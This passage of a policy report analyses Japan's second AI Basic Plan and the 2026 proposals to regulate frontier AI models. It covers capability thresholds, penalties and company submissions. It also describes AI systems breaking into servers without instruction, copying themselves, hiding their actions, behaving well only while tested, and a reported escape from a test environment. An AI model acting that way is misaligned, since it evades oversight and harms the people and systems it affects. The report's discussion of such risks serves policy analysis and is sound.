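This low estimate is hard to reconcile with what the plan says about science. Officials expect AI to transform the whole research process and allow discoveries that were previously out of reach. If that happened on a large scale, productivity should eventually rise by much more than 3 per cent. Officials may think the benefits will arrive after 2040, or the economists who made the estimate may have worked separately from the officials drafting the plan. The second explanation seems more likely, since the June draft had the same passage on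 science and growth but no footnote.

### Yearly revision and a 3.6-month doubling time

The second plan retains the commitment to yearly revision. The Japanese text again uses the phrase "every year for the time being", which the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) translates well as "annually for the foreseeable future".

AI may be improving too fast for that. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

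The two plans are about 6.7 months apart. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI can handle would have grown about 3.6-fold in that time, and would grow tenfold in a year. If the best model could handle two-hour tasks when the Cabinet adopted the first plan, the best model would handle tasks of about seven hours by the second plan and about twenty hours by the first plan's anniversary. An office that planned in December for an assistant that could draft a memo would, a year later, have a system that could do several days' work.

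METR's measure is limited for this comparison because its tasks are mostly in software, and the longest have answers that a computer can check. It also uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for work such as calculating a patient's dose. Completing tasks ten times as long doesn't mean producing ten times the economic value, and the trend could slow. METR didn't measure models on the dates of the two plans, so the 3.6-fold figure comes from applying its general growth rate to the time between them.

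The measure is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will help in a care home, where most of the work is physical. For policies on care, yearly revision is probably fast enough, and more frequent changes would only confuse the people trying to follow them. METR's tasks are a much better guide to cybersecurity, where the relevant skill is working with software and where the government most fears sudden progress.

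Ministries adopted YATA-Shield 41 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, while the plan came after 98 days. Officials can evidently respond to an emergency without a new plan. But they reacted only after Anthropic had announced Mythos, and they were fortunate that Anthropic had kept it private.

It would be better to tie some decisions to events than to revise the plan every 3.6 months, which would keep officials drafting all year. For example, the plan could require the Headquarters to meet within two weeks if an evaluator found that a new model could disable a power company's network without human help. At present, the plan has officials collect information and encourage ministries to review their rules voluntarily, but it does not require anyone to act when a model reaches a particular level of capability.

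### What business thought of it

The Japan Association of New Economy, which had found the first plan too complacent, sent 25 comments on the draft to the Cabinet Office on 23 June. It approved of reviewing the law continually so that the rules would fit actual conditions. It also supported the government's promise to be an early user of AI, but pointed out that the state's purchasing rules kept start-ups out by demanding long records of past contracts.

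The association worried mainly that a review of the Act would lead to more regulation. It wanted voluntary guidelines to remain the basis, and warned that frequent rule changes would make companies hesitate to launch products. It also opposed any duty to disclose how developers build and train their systems. The final plan keeps the review and the promise to encourage voluntary efforts, so officials accepted neither side completely. The objection to disclosure is reasonable for ordinary business applications but weaker for the most capable models, because the government can hardly judge their dangers from marketing material.

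The association also proposed reducing a company's legal liability for harm if it had followed the guidelines. Otherwise, it argued, companies had no incentive to follow soft law. This is a good argument, and critics of the AI Promotion Act had found the same weakness. But the change would make it harder for people harmed by AI to get compensation, and guidelines written for last year's systems might protect a company whose newest agent did something the drafters had never considered. In the final plan, the government promises only to keep studying who should bear responsibility.

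The association's comments on wording had mixed results. It objected to the draft's term for agentic AI, 自律行動型ＡＩ ("AI that acts autonomously"), because no agreed definition existed, and the final text uses エージェント型ＡＩ ("agent-type AI"). It found "human capabilities" vague, as a commenter on the first plan had, and officials again kept the phrase. It also asked for sovereignty to be defined partly by where AI runs and who manages it, but the final text does not include this.

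The association complained most strongly about the consultation, which lasted less than a week, and asked for about a month. Officials had defended a one-week consultation on the first plan by pointing to their year-end deadline. The speed of AI progress would be a poor reason for another short consultation. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by about a fifth in a month, compared with tenfold over the year until the next revision. Three more weeks of comments would have left the plan only slightly more out of date, and might have brought in objections from people who couldn't read a 21-page draft and reply within days.

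## The autumn 2026 proposals to regulate the most capable models

The government began its promised review of the AI Promotion Act in October 2026, when seven outside experts started to consider binding rules for the most capable models. By 27 November officials had the outline of a bill. It would require providers of such models to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and would let the state punish providers that disobeyed its orders. As of late November the government had not yet written the bill, and the outline set no capability threshold.

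### Seven experts and a tight schedule

The working group on the legal framework is part of the Expert Panel on AI Strategy. Officials set it up because of growing concern that highly capable AI could gravely endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The other members are Naoto Ikegai of Hitotsubashi University; Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo; the lawyers Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura; Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA; and Miho Naganuma, who works on digital policy for the business federation Keidanren.

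Three of them, Ikegai, Jun Okada and Tonomura, had already written a private proposal for a frontier AI law with two others. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) came out of the LDP's project team and never became law. It was stricter than the current proposal because it also required third-party safety checks. In their interim report of February 2025, the government's AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group recommended further study of rules for future risks once the promotion law was in place.

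The group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the members that debating only whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. The minutes do not name the members who gave opinions. One thought the voluntary collection of information under Article 16 worked in some cases and not in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that officials can use the article to analyse a case only after someone's rights have been infringed, and wondered whether they should be able to demand a report when harm was merely likely. A third noted that industry laws apply close to the point of use, so nothing covers the development and testing of a model.

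Officials acknowledged in the outline they gave the group on 18 November that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries they had conducted under Article 16. They did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. Critics of the Act had predicted this weakness, which appeared within about a year of the Act coming fully into force.

### One category out of four

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a first draft. They divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and risks into "specific" ones and all others. They saw a strong need for hard law only where a high-performance system poses a specific risk. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three combinations. For instance, defamation law is enough if someone uses the best model in the world to write a libellous article.

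The draft also separated companies that provide AI as a service from people who use it. Officials proposed to start with providers because existing laws do little to define their responsibilities, while criminal law and industry rules already apply to most harmful uses, such as a bank clerk using a chatbot to commit fraud.

The 18 November outline made the specific risks clearer. They are misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI, where any of these could seriously disrupt society. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) lists five things that officials wanted the law to contain:

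- a duty on providers to take measures against these risks
- a duty to report serious harm when it occurs, and to answer when the state asks for a report
- powers for the state to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for Japan AISI

Only the last item was entirely new since the 11 November draft, though that draft did not separate incident reports from reports on demand. Reports on demand matter more for prevention, because officials could request them before anything had gone wrong.

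### Where to draw the line

Officials have not yet chosen a test for deciding which models such a law would cover. They showed the group two foreign examples based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10^25 calculations. California and some other American states set the threshold at 10^26.

One member objected that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall, so the law would also have to measure what models can do. The objection is strong. If the computation needed halved every year, to take an invented rate, it would fall to a tenth in about 3.3 years. A model that took 10^26 calculations in 2026 would then take about 10^25 in early 2030. A year later, a developer could build an equally dangerous model and stay below both thresholds.

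Testing capability avoids that problem, but the results come later and are less certain. A company knows before training ends how much computation it has used, but it may not know whether its model can plan an attack on a power grid until someone has spent weeks testing it, and two testers may disagree. Members warned that companies will become timid if they can't tell whether a rule applies to them, and the outline promises clear and predictable criteria.

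In the outline, officials chose in principle to define the law's scope by capability. The law would cover AI that could play a central role in causing serious harm, and officials would consider exempting systems whose specialised design makes them low-risk. This is better than the draft's "certain level of performance", because a small model exceptionally good at designing pathogens could be covered even if it was mediocre at everything else. But the outline gives developers no test for determining whether the law would cover their models.

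The proposals would mostly not apply to companies that build products on someone else's model. If a travel agency puts a frontier model into its booking service, officials think the model's provider should take the safety measures, and they would be cautious about giving the agency the same duties. This spares thousands of small firms, but an agency that gives a safe model access to too many systems can create a danger the model's developer never tested for.

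The other criterion is use in Japan. Officials wrote that a foreign company's service should "naturally" come under the law if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. They reasoned that a company abroad can't be expected to know it has duties in Japan unless it has customers there.

But a model can cause harm in Japan without having customers there. Claude Mythos might not have qualified, because so few institutions in Japan had access to it. A criminal group abroad could also attack a Japanese hospital with a model that nobody in Japan had ever used. Members themselves also raised the problem of open-weight models. Sometimes nobody knows who made one, so there may be no provider to send an order to.

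### Penalties for disobedience

In the outline, officials ruled out punishing companies directly for how they develop or use AI. They proposed "indirect" penalties, which would apply only when a company fails to respond to the state. A provider with careless safeguards would break its duty, but officials could not fine it for that alone.

The outline was not quite consistent about when penalties would apply. One passage would penalize companies for ignoring a recommendation or a request for a report, while the list of provisions would penalize them for breaching the reporting duty or an order. In the later, clearer version, officials would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation, and impose a penalty only if it disobeyed the order, according to a Kyodo report relayed by Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

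There is a good case for this procedure. Nobody can yet specify adequate safeguards for a model that doesn't exist, and a company should not face a fine for missing a standard it could not have known. With an order, the company knows exactly what it has to do. It also works well for faults that persist, such as a chatbot that keeps explaining how to break into computers.

It works much less well when the first failure causes a disaster. If a provider's neglect lets someone make a biological weapon, officials can order better safeguards afterwards, but the company won't have disobeyed any order. At the first meeting, members mentioned emergency orders and direct punishment as options where public safety was at stake. The outline rejects direct penalties and doesn't include a separate emergency procedure.

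The reporting duties have more force. A provider that hid a serious incident would break the law even if it had not been warned first, and one that refused a request for information could also face a penalty. These duties are probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because the government has had to rely on whatever companies choose to share.

Officials had not stated the size of the penalties by 18 November. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later version includes fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also describes on-site inspections, penalties for false reports, and a power to name companies that ignore recommendations or orders. The agency reports on the outline do not contain these details, so they warrant caution until the government publishes a bill. If the figure is right,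 the maximum fine would be about thirty times South Korea's, but below the $1 million that the American state laws allow and far below the EU's maximum of 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide sales. A large developer could easily pay such a fine but would find inspections and the threat of prison harder to ignore.

### A foreign model that helps with attacks

Suppose a developer with no office in Japan releases a general-purpose model, and two million people in Japan start using it. No one has yet attacked a waterworks, but a security researcher in Osaka discovers that, with a little extra prompting, the model will write a working program to shut down the pumps at a common type of waterworks.

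| Stage | Present Act | November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer may follow voluntary guidelines | The developer must take safety measures, but needs no permission to release |
| Officials want its test results | They can ask | They can demand a report and penalise a refusal |
| They find the safeguards too weak | They can give guidance or advice | They can recommend changes and then order them |
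| The developer does nothing | They can repeat the advice | They can penalise it for disobeying the order |
| Someone attacks a waterworks | Officials can study the case | The developer must report serious harm |

Under the present Act, the Cabinet Office could write to the developer, as it did to X Corp. over the Grok images, and wait for a response. Even the part of Article 16 on analysing cases fits poorly, because no one has suffered harm yet. Police could prosecute an attacker under criminal law, but that would not change the model.

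Under the proposals, when the researcher called, officials could require the developer to report what it knew about the weakness, and Japan AISI could assess the safeguards. The developer would also have had a legal reason to look for the weakness before release. According to Kyodo, the safety measures include making models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. Faisal adds that providers of models with offensive cyber abilities would have to verify their users' identities. A developer could then let a waterworks engineer use the model to test the pumps while refusing the same request from an anonymous account.

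This process could be too slow, because attackers may exploit a new flaw almost at once. In a hypothetical case where officials took two weeks to obtain a report, three to assess it and make a recommendation, and four more to issue an order, anyone could use the model for those nine weeks. Legal procedures seldom move faster than that. The outline also doesn't settle what an order could require. An order might require fixing the safeguards or suspending the service in Japan, but a suspension would stop ordinary users more reliably than attackers.

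The outline specifies whether foreign firms are covered, but not how to make them comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all operate in Japan and would have business to lose. A fine would be hard to collect from a developer without staff or assets in the country. The developer could ignore the order, and the government would have to ask app stores, payment companies or a foreign regulator for help. Members of the working group worried that weak enforcement abroad would leave Japanese companies carrying most of the burden.

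### Misuse and loss of control

On 9 November, two days before officials presented their draft, Prime Minister Takaichi spoke online to an international meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. She said cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, such as loss of control and its use in cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). The next day, AI strategy minister Toshiharu Furukawa told reporters that she had also said Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules.

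The proposals share this concern, though some news reports do not make this clear. Jiji's account of the draft bill, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), presents it as a response to cyberattacks. Kyodo's account, as relayed in Chinese, describes the bill's purpose as addressing threats such as AI going out of control. So does an earlier Kyodo report on the 11 November meeting, relayed by ifeng's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026). The official papers support Kyodo's account, since unexpected behaviour was part of the working group's task from the start and the outline gives both it and misuse as reasons for the law.

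Unexpected behaviour is broader than loss of control and usually milder. Kyodo gives the example of an AI system that unexpectedly breaks into another company's servers, which providers would have to prevent. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a delivery is late, and the agent breaks into the haulier's computer to look. No one told it to, and the harm could be serious, but the company can still switch it off. In a loss of control, the company could not switch it off, perhaps because the agent had copied itself elsewhere or learned to hide what it was doing.

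A provider can show fairly easily that its model refuses dangerous requests, for example by asking it a thousand questions about explosives in several languages and counting how many it answers. It is much harder to show that a model will never behave in a way nobody anticipated, partly because a model that detected the test could behave well until the test was over. Officials would need specialists able to judge the developer's evidence, and Japan AISI's published roadmap doesn't yet schedule tests for deception or loss of control. Unless that changes, the duty concerning unexpected behaviour may in practice mean limiting what agents can access and reporting what goes wrong.

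The more basic gap is that the new duties may not cover a model before its release. A model may escape its developer's control during training or internal testing, before it has any customers, and Mythos got out of a closed test environment before Anthropic announced it. The 11 November draft left open how to treat research, development and service provision. A week later, the outline placed the new duties on companies that provide AI services. Depending on how the bill is worded, a developer that already had other services in Japan might have to report such an escape, but one without any probably would not.

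This limit is partly realistic, because Japan can set conditions for entering its market but has little power over a laboratory in San Francisco that sells nothing in Japan. It also means that the proposals would not prevent a dangerous model from being built. For people mainly worried about loss of control, they would provide information and some leverage.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sakana AI and OpenAI kept their written submissions private.

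Anthropic went furthest in favour of regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government supervision only for developers of the most advanced models. It wanted binding requirements to include reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also proposed that several countries accept the same evaluation and report, and that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty.

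Google advised against a "rigid" approach and against any duties before release. It wanted incident reporting to match the existing rules for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had already caused serious damage in Japan. Google's version would not require anyone to report the Osaka researcher's discovery, because the pumps were still running. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size, nationality or policy on open weights.

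SB Intuitions, SoftBank's developer of Japanese language models, asked officials to request only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to work the same way for foreign services, so that domestic companies would not be the only ones paying for compliance.

All three positions fit the companies' interests. Rules for frontier developers would cost Anthropic less to meet if they resembled what it already does, and they would also bind its closest rivals. Google has products in many markets, so it has good reason to fear a separate approval process in each. A smaller Japanese developer gains if its foreign competitors bear the same costs. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, and Anthropic's argument carries more weight because the company asked for duties that would apply to itself.

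Officials adopted much of what they heard. Under the outline, the rules would align with foreign law, respect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and cover foreign services. The outline omits Anthropic's proposal for six-monthly risk reports. It also rejects Google's narrowest proposal, since the government could collect information when serious harm was likely as well as after it had happened. On the central question of whether to have binding rules at all, the government has moved away from what the Japan Association of New Economy asked for in June.

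### An exception that could grow

Officials present the proposals as an exception to their general approach to AI. They write in the outline that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that the policy of promoting research, adoption and competitiveness does not need to change. They also reject a single law for all AI risks. The government still wants wider use of the technology it plans to regulate. Takaichi had said on 1 October that using high-performance AI across society was indispensable to Japan's growth strategy.

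That description is accurate for the proposals as they stood in late November. Most AI companies in Japan would have no new duties. Developers would not need a licence, and the state could not block a release in advance. The freedom to train on copyrighted works and the relaxed rules on personal data would remain.

Even so, the change in principle is considerable. The proposed amendment would create a legal category defined by what a model can do and attach duties to it, backed by penalties. It would be the first Japanese statute on AI to impose any duty that starts at a capability threshold.

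The category could also expand without another vote in the Diet. If the law covers any model able to play a central part in a serious cyberattack, only a few may qualify at first. As AI improves, cheaper and smaller models will reach the same level, and after some years an ordinary office assistant might qualify. The government would then have to either raise the threshold, accepting a danger it had once thought worth regulating, or supervise far more companies than it had planned. The requirement of substantial use in Japan would slow the expansion by exempting small providers, but the largest services would still become subject to the law one after another. A fixed threshold based on computation would be less likely to have this effect, but it would miss efficient models that are just as dangerous.

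Officials put off deciding where to set the threshold, who can change it, and how many users count as enough. Those decisions will determine how narrow the exception is.

### From the year-end plan to a third Basic Plan

The government intended to publish an overall plan for reform by the end of 2026. It wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, according to a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Faisal expects the government to submit it in the ordinary session of 2027, which opens in January. Even if the Diet passed the bill by summer, companies would presumably have some months to prepare before it took effect, as they did with parts of the present Act.

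On 30 October the communications ministry also began discussing an update to the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which it shares with the economy ministry. It plans to complete the update in March 2027. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026) describes a proposal to reorganise the advice on AI agents and robots by whether the developer, the provider or the user is responsible for it. The measures include giving a system only the permissions it needs and stopping it when it behaves abnormally. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent might be allowed to order gloves but not medicines, and would halt if an order came to ten times the usual amount. Although a hospital could ignore the guidelines, these measures would do more against ordinary agent failures than the planned law, which would not apply to such an agent because it would never be capable enough.

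Another panel, on AI and digital reform, first met on 24 November. 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) reported that it discussed liability for contracts that AI agents make, including orders that exceed a budget, and how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals AI may do. The panel planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year. The second AI Basic Plan had promised only to keep studying liability, with no deadline.

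The government plans to bring these strands together around June 2027, when it is due to complete its wider AI and digital reforms and reflect them in a third AI Basic Plan. Material that officials prepared for the plan in October, summarised by 日本時事新聞, describes a Japan of 2030 in which civil servants leave routine forms to AI and concentrate on difficult cases. The state would use its data to find people who need help, without waiting for them to apply. AI would draft nursing records and referral letters, help factories share what their most skilled workers know, and analyse damage after an earthquake. Officials also plan to survey companies and workers to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI and what may happen to jobs and wages.

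Most of this would be useful, and much of it was already technically possible in 2026. The forecast is oddly modest for a set of papers that also includes the plan for the working group on the legal framework. One part describes AI drafting referral letters in 2030, while another covers AI whose unexpected behaviour could endanger lives. These are compatible, because hospitals adopt technology more slowly than attackers do. But officials preparing the third plan will have to decide whether the systems they now want to regulate as a danger should also change what they expect from AI at work.
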